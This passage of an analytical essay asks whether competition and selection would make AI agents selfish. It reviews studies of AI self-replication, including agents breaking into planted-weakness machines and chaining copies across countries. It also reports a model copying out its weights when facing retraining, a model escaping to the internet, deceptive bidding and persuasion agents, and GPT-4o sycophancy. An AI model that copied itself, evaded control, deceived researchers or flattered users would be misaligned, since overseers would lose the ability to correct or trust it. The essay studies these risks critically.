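Models that copied their weights directly adapted much less. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Working models improved on the block-catching task only from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average, and most populations at the highest mutation rate died out. Twelve populations at that rate stopped mutating because an error had turned the line of code that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. They kept making perfect copies but could no longer evolve. A capable AI system that copied its own files might likewise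 spread without improving its ability to do so.

These results come from toy models, and larger ones are expensive to rebuild in this way. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, was used to train a new model from scratch. After about two days of training on a data-centre chip, the new model had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. This is a further reason to expect capable agents to evolve through their prompts, notes and code instead.

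*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) isolates selection by calculation. The players in these games are programs that can read each other's code. The calculation starts with equal numbers of cooperators, deceivers and plain payoff maximisers, all using the model Kimi-K2. Each type then becomes more common if it earns more than the average. In one game, the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over. Learning cannot explain this, because the types never change, but people wrote the agents' objectives and the copying was only simulated. It is mildly encouraging that deceivers didn't win, although a payoff maximiser has no commitment to honesty either.

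### Selection for coding ability

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Boudry counts as breeding, works with much more capable agents. It began with one coding agent, whose offspring inherited its Python code, including its tools and working routines. The underlying language model stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, a parent read the records of its own test performance, proposed an improvement and rewrote its code to include it.

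The system chose parents mainly by their scores on coding tests, but it also favoured agents with fewer offspring so that it would explore neglected lineages. Every agent that could still edit code stayed in an archive and could become a parent later. The original agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and the best agent solved 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

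Selection was only part of the cause, because the language model used its knowledge of programming to propose the changes. Zhang and colleagues tested two altered versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could not use their improved abilities to design their successors. In the other, the system always built on its latest working version instead of choosing among many. Both did worse than the full system. The second result is some evidence that choosing among variants helped, but that version also lacked the archive, which had kept weaker agents whose descendants sometimes performed well.

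The gains from the SWE-bench run carried over to Polyglot, a test that run had not used for selection. Its best agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. Zhang and colleagues also reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. People can evidently get useful coding by selecting for it, as Boudry would expect. But the agents ran in isolated environments under time limits, and the coding tests did not measure honesty or safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting on such tests could amplify faults the tests don't measure.

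One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This is closer to selecting for fitness in the sense of leaving good descendants, although people still define what counts as productive.

### Cooperation across generations

Selection can also favour agents that help each other. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one player could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but an individual can get ahead by accepting gifts and giving nothing. Players could see how generous their partners had recently been and refuse to give to selfish ones.

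After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, so the new agents inherited short pieces of advice. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, while those using GPT-4o became slightly less so. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

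Small differences in initial generosity may have strongly affected whether Claude's groups became cooperative. In the three runs that did, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that did not. Letting agents spend resources to punish each other seemed to help Claude's groups but hurt Gemini's, whose agents punished in about 14% of encounters and destroyed much of their group's resources.

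Selection explains at least some of the cooperation. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were increasingly more generous than the agents they replaced, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that each model may rewrite advice with its own bias.

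An invented example shows how selection and rewriting combine. Suppose 12 agents give 45% on average, but the six survivors give 50%. If the six new agents rewrite the survivors' advice and give 56%, the group's average rises to 53%. Selection accounts for five of the eight points and rewriting for the other three. Choosing survivors at random would, on average, remove the five points from selection but leave the effect of rewriting.

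The agents may also be imitating their training data. The researchers point out that games like this may be more common in one model's training data than in another's, and an agent that has read about the game may already know that reciprocity works. Still, the experiment is good evidence that competition between agents need not make them selfish towards each other. It does not show that they would be generous to people, because no people took part in the game. Agents that cooperate well could also collude to fix prices, as Vallinder and Hughes note.

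### Competing for customers and votes

Companies often reward AI systems for persuading people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this might affect two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about the same subject. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the two. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the more popular message. They instructed the models to be truthful throughout.

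In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, detected problems before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
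| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The paper's most striking number is a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular.

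The abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing that it pairs come from different versions of the training. For the election, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

This is selection among messages followed by learning in a single model. There was only one round, and no models competed to leave descendants. The main comparison was with the untrained models, so it does not show how much of the change came from the readers' choices. Training on randomly chosen messages would help show this. The results are still a warning to anyone who trains repeatedly on customer approval, because small increases could build up over many rounds. El and Zou did not test whether they do.

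### Agents that learn from success

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts by describing their abilities to a client who couldn't check them. After one session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers say that deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. But the experiment had only one round of rewriting and didn't copy or remove any agents, so it is a study of learning and could not show that kind of stability.

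The agents were also deceptive from the start. Without being told they could deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. After they rewrote their instructions, they did so in 90% to 98%. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more clearly, by 12 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. One might expect such high starting rates from models that imitate sales talk, though the instruction to win the contract may have been enough to cause them.

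Ying and colleagues also had some agents revise their instructions with honesty as a guide. One of these, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract. However, the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five deceptive claims per session, while agents without this guidance made fewer than four. Honest guidance did help in unfamiliar contests, where Qwen agents that had learned with it won 67% of the time, compared with 11% to 22% for agents with unrevised instructions. Qwen agents that had learned to deceive won all of these contests.

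*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied a less dramatic kind of drift. Agents solved maths problems either directly or with a coding tool, which cost more but was more accurate. Each agent could read a record of its earlier choices and rewards, but its weights did not change. After five rounds of easy problems, an agent trained to use the tool used it on 17% of hard problems, down from 57%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%.

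The agent seems to have lowered its own score, although the researchers call its behavior self-interested. Skipping the tool saved 0.5 points, and a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5. The drop in tool use therefore saved about 0.2 points per problem, while the drop in accuracy lost about 0.7. The agent had carried a habit from easy problems to hard ones, where it no longer helped. Lin and colleagues cite the work as evidence that small changes can compound into "catastrophic misalignment", a much stronger claim than this result supports.

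In another test by Han and colleagues, eight agents chose whether to collude over three rounds, and all of them could see what the others had earned. Collusion succeeded only if enough agents joined in. When two or four were enough, early successes encouraged more agents to collude, and in one example the number rose from five to seven to all eight. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero. In a separate bargaining game, agents trained to stick to their assigned roles continued to do so over six rounds, while agents without this training increasingly abandoned theirs.

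All the agents in this experiment used the same model and saw the same history, so the results are better evidence of learning from others than of some variants outcompeting the rest. Copying successful neighbours can still amount to selection among behaviours.

What an agent learns can still affect later selection if its successors inherit it. Lin and colleagues planted 40 attacks in Hermes, a framework for agents that update themselves, and report that all 40 persisted. This is evidence of heredity, but an attack can persist in a lineage without helping that lineage spread.

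### Resource gathering that nobody rewarded

None of these experiments has shown agents evolving to gather resources without a reward or a prompt to do so. In the giving game, the agents accumulated resources, but they were instructed to, and the richest survived. The bidding agents sought contracts because winning them was their stated goal. The coding agents could improve their scores only by changing their own code, and had no way to obtain more computing time.

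Hintze's tiny models had no stated goals and needed computing power to reproduce, so they would have been good candidates for studying whether selection leads agents to gather resources. But each model in the population of 100 received a fixed amount of computing power and could not take any from the others. In a separate lineage, the computing power needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Those models evolved to use fewer resources rather than gather more, but Hintze had rewarded this directly by scoring them on how reliably they reproduced and how little computing power they used to do it.

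A better test would let agents obtain extra memory or computing time while researchers selected them only for success at some other task. The prompts would not mention resources. Researchers would also run a second population with randomly chosen survivors to measure how much the agents took without selection. If agents took more and more only in the selected population, selection would have favoured resource gathering as a by-product. Researchers would then have to check whether the agents were planning to acquire resources or had inherited a habit that helped them succeed at the task.

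## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves

An ecosystem scenario requires AI systems that multiply without anyone's permission, whereas tools have always multiplied with human help. Washburne notes that people developed the obsidian blade into swords, scalpels and butter knives. To multiply without permission, an agent has to obtain its weights and computing power, install a working copy and keep that copy running when people try to remove it.

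The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests these four steps separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries would pass about half the time. Passing the steps separately is also easier than completing them in sequence. An agent with an independent 50% chance at each of the four steps would complete them all only about 6% of the time.

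Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute also reported that no model had spontaneously tried to copy itself in its tests.

### Copying to a computer the agent can already use

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems ten trials each to make a complete copy of themselves. A trial succeeded if the system set up a separate, running copy of itself on another device without human help. Eleven of the 32 systems managed it. Larger models tended to do better. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in one of its ten trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded in seven. In an earlier study, the group had reported success in five of ten trials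 with Llama 3.1 70B and nine of ten with Qwen2.5 72B.

Ten trials are too few to show that the other 21 systems couldn't copy themselves. A system with a 10% chance of success in each trial would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

However, the trials mainly tested installation rather than escape from a company. Pan and colleagues chose mostly open-weight models, so the agents already had their weights, and the researchers gave them access to the second device. A trial ended once the copy was running and responding, so the agents did not have to protect it from anyone.

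Pan and colleagues also saw some systems copy themselves without explicit instructions after the systems found evidence, during an unrelated task, that people planned to shut them down. This shows that a model can decide to copy itself, but a few successful runs are weak evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary work.

### Copying that nobody requested

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on tasks without asking them to make copies. In one task, the agent managed an online service that had to respond within 50 milliseconds. When demand rose, the agent could start more copies of its own service, and two more were enough.

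Claude Sonnet 4 started two copies in each of its ten trials. Qwen2.5 72B started more copies than it needed in all ten of its trials, for a total of 66. OpenAI's o4-mini started too many in six trials. GPT-4o did so in only one, but it started 38 copies in total, so it must have started about 20 in that trial.

The paper reports that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". That phrase is too dramatic, since an overcautious administrator might have done the same. The agents were in charge of the service, and adding copies was a sensible way to keep it running. They also used computers that the researchers had assigned to them, so the task did not test whether they would take computing power without permission.

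The results are more interesting as an example of a trait that uses extra resources without any apparent plan to gain power. If a company kept the agents that responded fastest, it might spread the habit of starting too many copies. If it also considered computing costs, it would probably select against the habit.

Step-by-step reasoning did not make the agents copy themselves more. With it switched on, Qwen3 32B started too many copies in eight trials instead of ten, and Qwen3 8B in five instead of seven, although differences this small could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also gave four models instructions that either forbade using more of the computers' resources or included a threat of shutdown. None of the four copied itself in more trials under either condition. For example, o4-mini made copies in nine of ten trials normally, two under the ban and three under the threat.

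### Copying to computers the agent breaks into

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested a harder version of the task. They told agents to break into another computer on a test network and set up a working model there. The researchers had planted a weakness in each target. The table shows results for the first target, with refusals counted separately.

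| Agent | Model it installed | Working copies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 (0%) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 |
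| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 |

Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers, so these agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The highest figure, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, is therefore the rate at which Claude installed Qwen, not itself. The new agent would not have Claude's hacking ability, so in the next round we should expect it to succeed at something like Qwen's rate of 19%.

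Counting refusals as failures greatly lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate, to 7% (9 of 124 runs). But the model refused inconsistently, and further training can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so refusals would do little to stop someone who wanted to release a self-copying agent.

Some copies could make further copies. Successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B copied themselves to a second target in 10 of 114 runs and to a third in 6 of 94, not counting 327 refusals at the third. At these rates, an agent with one try at each target would succeed at all three about once in 930 attempts. The researchers' software usually started each new round. When the agents had to launch their successors themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

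Qwen3.6-27B completed a longer chain. The researchers gave it one prompt on a computer in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next without human help. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a similar project, in which researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions built a prototype virus that uses open-weight models to spread. The virus runs those models on the computers it infects, so its creators would not have to pay for more computing power as it spread.

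### Small models on cheap devices

Powerful computers are scarce and their owners usually watch them, so a self-copying agent might spread more easily on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, and found that a nine-billion-parameter model could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. This is good evidence that a small model can install models on unfamiliar devices, whereas an ordinary worm only works on devices its author prepared for.

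Running a model on cheap hardware can be very slow. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 50,000 tokens to make one copy would take about a day and a half. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such agents to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in about two months.

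Zhou and Freeman tested the whole process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the full copying cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the process from a separate server. The devices also had an entry point that required no login, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world.

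Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right about self-replication if the term means that a system sets up a copy that can do the same, because the copies could not have continued the process if someone had switched off the separate server. The experiments were also a poor test of hacking, because the way in was already open. Whether the model had agency matters less for the argument about selection, because computer worms spread without it.

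Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Anthropic stressed that it had not demonstrated a rogue system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

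Anthropic also tested whether agents could benefit from notes that earlier agents left. Digital Trends reports that the success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The article doesn't give the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how much of the rise could be due to chance.

If the result is reliable, it is good evidence that agents can inherit useful information without changing their weights. It would not by itself be evidence of selection, because each generation could have added to what the last one learned. For selection to contribute, agents with better notes would also have to leave more successors than agents with worse ones.

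### Prompts that copy themselves

A piece of text can spread between AI systems without obtaining any weights or computing power. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in a laboratory in 2024 with a prompt that copied itself. According to Air and colleagues, the prompt spread between applications built on language models through the stored documents that those applications consult. The applications' owners were already running the models, so the prompt only had to be passed on.

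Those owners could also stop such a prompt without finding every copy, by changing how their applications treat the documents they read.

### How far the test conditions explain the results

Security experts have criticised the planted weaknesses in Palisade's tests. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects that even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the results look far less frightening. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked a real company's defences. They also told the agents which computer to attack. They think that finding computers both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the agent would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

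These are strong reasons not to treat 33% as the chance of success on the internet, but weaker reasons to expect agents to keep failing against better defences. On the same target, success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later. That comparison measures the ability to hack the target and install a model on it, but open-weight models have also improved at this. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs.

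Another objection is that people told the agents to copy themselves. This matters a great deal for judging whether today's models would try to spread without being told to. There is some evidence that they can try under unusual conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition, after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. But the experiment was designed to provoke such behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests found no spontaneous attempts.

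The source of the instruction to copy matters less for selection. In Palisade's longest chain, each agent passed the original prompt to its successor along with the weights, so the instruction was an inherited trait. A person had to write it only once, and an agent that failed to pass it on would probably have left no further descendants. The population would not need a drive to reproduce as long as its members kept following the instruction.

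That person might well be a criminal. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worry more about criminals using AI to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control by itself. A criminal could supply the initial plan and keep improving the agent, as Conficker's author did. But if the harm depended on that person's guidance, it would be poor evidence that selection alone can lead to dominance.

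File size is a more practical obstacle. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and an unexpected transfer of that size might alert a company, although companies that work with AI routinely move files that large. Some agents in Palisade's tests also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without anyone suggesting it, instead of sending them from the previous computer.

Smaller models are easier to move. A model with nine billion parameters is about 18 gigabytes and would take 24 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. Many households would not notice a download of that size, though they might notice slower streaming. Large file sizes are therefore a better safeguard for data centres that monitor their traffic than for homes without monitoring.

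### From a successful copy to an evolving population

None of these tests measured a reproduction number under real defences. If each copy gets one try at each suitable computer it finds, its reproduction number is the number of computers it tries before someone removes it, multiplied by its chance of success on each. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy would have to try more than three computers for the population to grow. At Qwen3.5-122B's 6% rate against Palisade's third target, it would have to try at least 16.

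The supply of vulnerable computers might limit copying more than time does. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that tried one computer an hour could try 240 in that time, if it could find that many vulnerable computers with the right hardware and its activity was no more noticeable than an ordinary intruder's. If each agent could find only two, the population would shrink even at a 40% success rate, because each would make an average of 0.8 copies.

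A better test would use a closed network with monitoring software and a security team allowed to remove any agent it found. The researchers would release several copies without a list of targets and count how many working successors each copy left. They would also have to vary the number of suitable computers, since an agent that spreads easily where every machine has a powerful chip might die out where only one in a thousand does.

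Evolution would also require differences that the copies inherit. In Palisade's tests, agents set up their copies with different file locations and startup scripts. Nobody has shown that such differences persist over several generations or affect how many further copies an agent makes. Anthropic's notes are a more promising source of useful variation because they can record what worked.

Researchers could test whether selection acts on agents' notes by starting several lineages with the same weights but different notes. In one set of runs, each copy would inherit its parent's notes. In another, each copy would receive notes from a randomly chosen agent in the previous generation. If some notes helped their carriers leave more working copies, and the copies resembled their parents, those notes should become more common in the first set of runs. They should gain no such advantage in the second,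 because the number of copies an agent left would not affect how many agents received its notes.

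## What competition among AI firms and users has rewarded

Almost every AI system now running does so because a person or company wanted it. Firms run more copies of the models their customers use, and developers build on the open-weight models they like. Some selfish traits should already be spreading in this market if Hendrycks is right that competition favours them, but they should have trouble spreading if Boudry is right that buyers reward docility.

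### How ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

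In this stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

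An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the individual scores are the same.

OpenAI then tried the new version on a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the trial users' reaction. User approval had favoured flattery twice, first among responses in training and then among versions of the model. El and Zou found something similar with simulated readers, but OpenAI's users were real. The case is good evidence for Hendrycks's claim that an AI system can spread by appearing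 useful, and the model need not have planned anything.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could act this fast because it controlled every copy in ChatGPT, whereas a developer that had published the weights could not have recalled them.

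OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when trial users liked the model. If the company keeps this promise, a flattering version will have to pass the new tests as well as please users.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Removing the whole model proved harder. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) said some of them had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The protests delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by about six months, until 13 February 2026.

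Users protested again before the second removal. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes thousands of messages arriving during a live interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The #keep4o movement accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). OpenAI removed the model anyway, saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates is about 100,000 people.

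That percentage probably understates how many people preferred the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. That is still a small minority, but such a minority had been enough to reverse the decision in August.

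The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such attachment did not surprise him, since people also form strong feelings for cars and houses. An owner can keep an old car out of fondness, and users' fondness can protect a model in the same way, without any plan to make people love it. This resembles Hendrycks's example of an agent that a firm keeps because removing it would be too disruptive. GPT-4o's protection was temporary, though, and OpenAI could switch the model off whenever it was willing to upset those customers.

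Some of GPT-4o's traits survived in newer models after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI says that feedback from the model's supporters directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. Hendrycks would count this imitation as retention. But warmth isn't necessarily harmful, and the newer models had more safeguards to discourage the relationships some people had formed with GPT-4o. Many of GPT-4o's supporters found GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI seems to have tried to keep what people liked and remove what harmed them, but its retirement notice includes no measurements of how well it separated the two.

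Some users tried to preserve the model themselves. OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o through its API, the service that lets other software use its models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that people were using it to set up their own versions. A version that only calls the API depends on OpenAI, which can close the service. But an open-weight model trained on GPT-4o's replies could keep some of its manner after the original is gone, and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

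### What developers copied on Hugging Face

One company makes the decisions about ChatGPT, while thousands of developers decide which models on Hugging Face to build on. One family that Laufer and colleagues traced there began with IBM's language model granite-3.1. Of that model's 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantised (compressed to need less memory). Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

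Some models leave far more descendants than others, as natural selection requires. Across the site, quantised models were much less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants. But this compares kinds of copy, and doesn't show whether honest models leave more descendants than dishonest ones.

To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata consists of short labels that record such things as the model's licence, languages and task. Related models had similar labels, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would have made each child differ from the parent in its own way, so something must have been pushing the children in the same direction.

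Customers are one possible cause, and developers' software is another. On average, a derived model's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had documentation containing words such as "automatically generated". These words appeared mainly in kinds of model made with particular tools, so the tools probably added them. One popular program can make the same change to thousands of models, whether or not the change helps any of them spread.

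Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs. If that rate held, a licence would have about a 20% chance of surviving ten generations unchanged. Most changes made the licence more permissive. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. Developers most often replaced it with the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which contain no such provisions, and some may have broken the original agreement by doing so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards openness is stronger than developers' fear of legal enforcement.

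Dropping a licence restriction is the closest the study comes to a selfish trait, because it could make a model easier to copy while harming the people whom the restriction protected. But the study measured how licences changed between parent and child models, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. It did not test whether permissively licensed models left more descendants. A change of licence also may not change how a model behaves, and the study did not measure flattery, deception, resource gathering or resistance to removal.

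Which model on the site was most successful depends on how success is measured. The most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, which Laufer and colleagues think people may use for content moderation. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Someone who looked only at downloads might therefore conclude that the market rewards safety tools.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

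How AI companies treat their own safety rules is evidence of whether competition makes them less careful. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

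Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

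Anthropic cited competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment, which is a very clear example of the pressure Hendrycks describes. But it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careless rival overtakes it during a pause, "has not yet arisen". The prospect of competition was therefore enough for Anthropic to change the policy.

Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons besides competition in an accompanying post. It says it had found it much harder than expected to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. It also says governments had been slow to act and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic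 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will wait if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its competitors with similar models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation where a leader has most reason to cut corners in the model by Armstrong et al.

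Competitors have also copied precautions from each other. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed it. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. This suggests that a safety practice can spread among rivals while the burden is small. Pausing would have been a heavy burden, and Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it.

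### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's actions later in 2026 fit Hendrycks's account less well. On 20 September, a model it was training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the same month, it abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

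Anthropic took precautions too, though smaller ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company delayed a stage of training to improve safety and temporarily stopped some tests that gave models access to the internet.

OpenAI's decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for Boudry's view. OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without help, but found harmful traits in it. It later said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

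That cost may have been modest, however. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation. In October it had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of the model it replaced. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI places Terra in its highest category of hacking ability. A model can qualify, for example, if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for an earlier Astra model. A company willing to delay one product for seven weeks while selling others might still be unwilling to fall a year behind.

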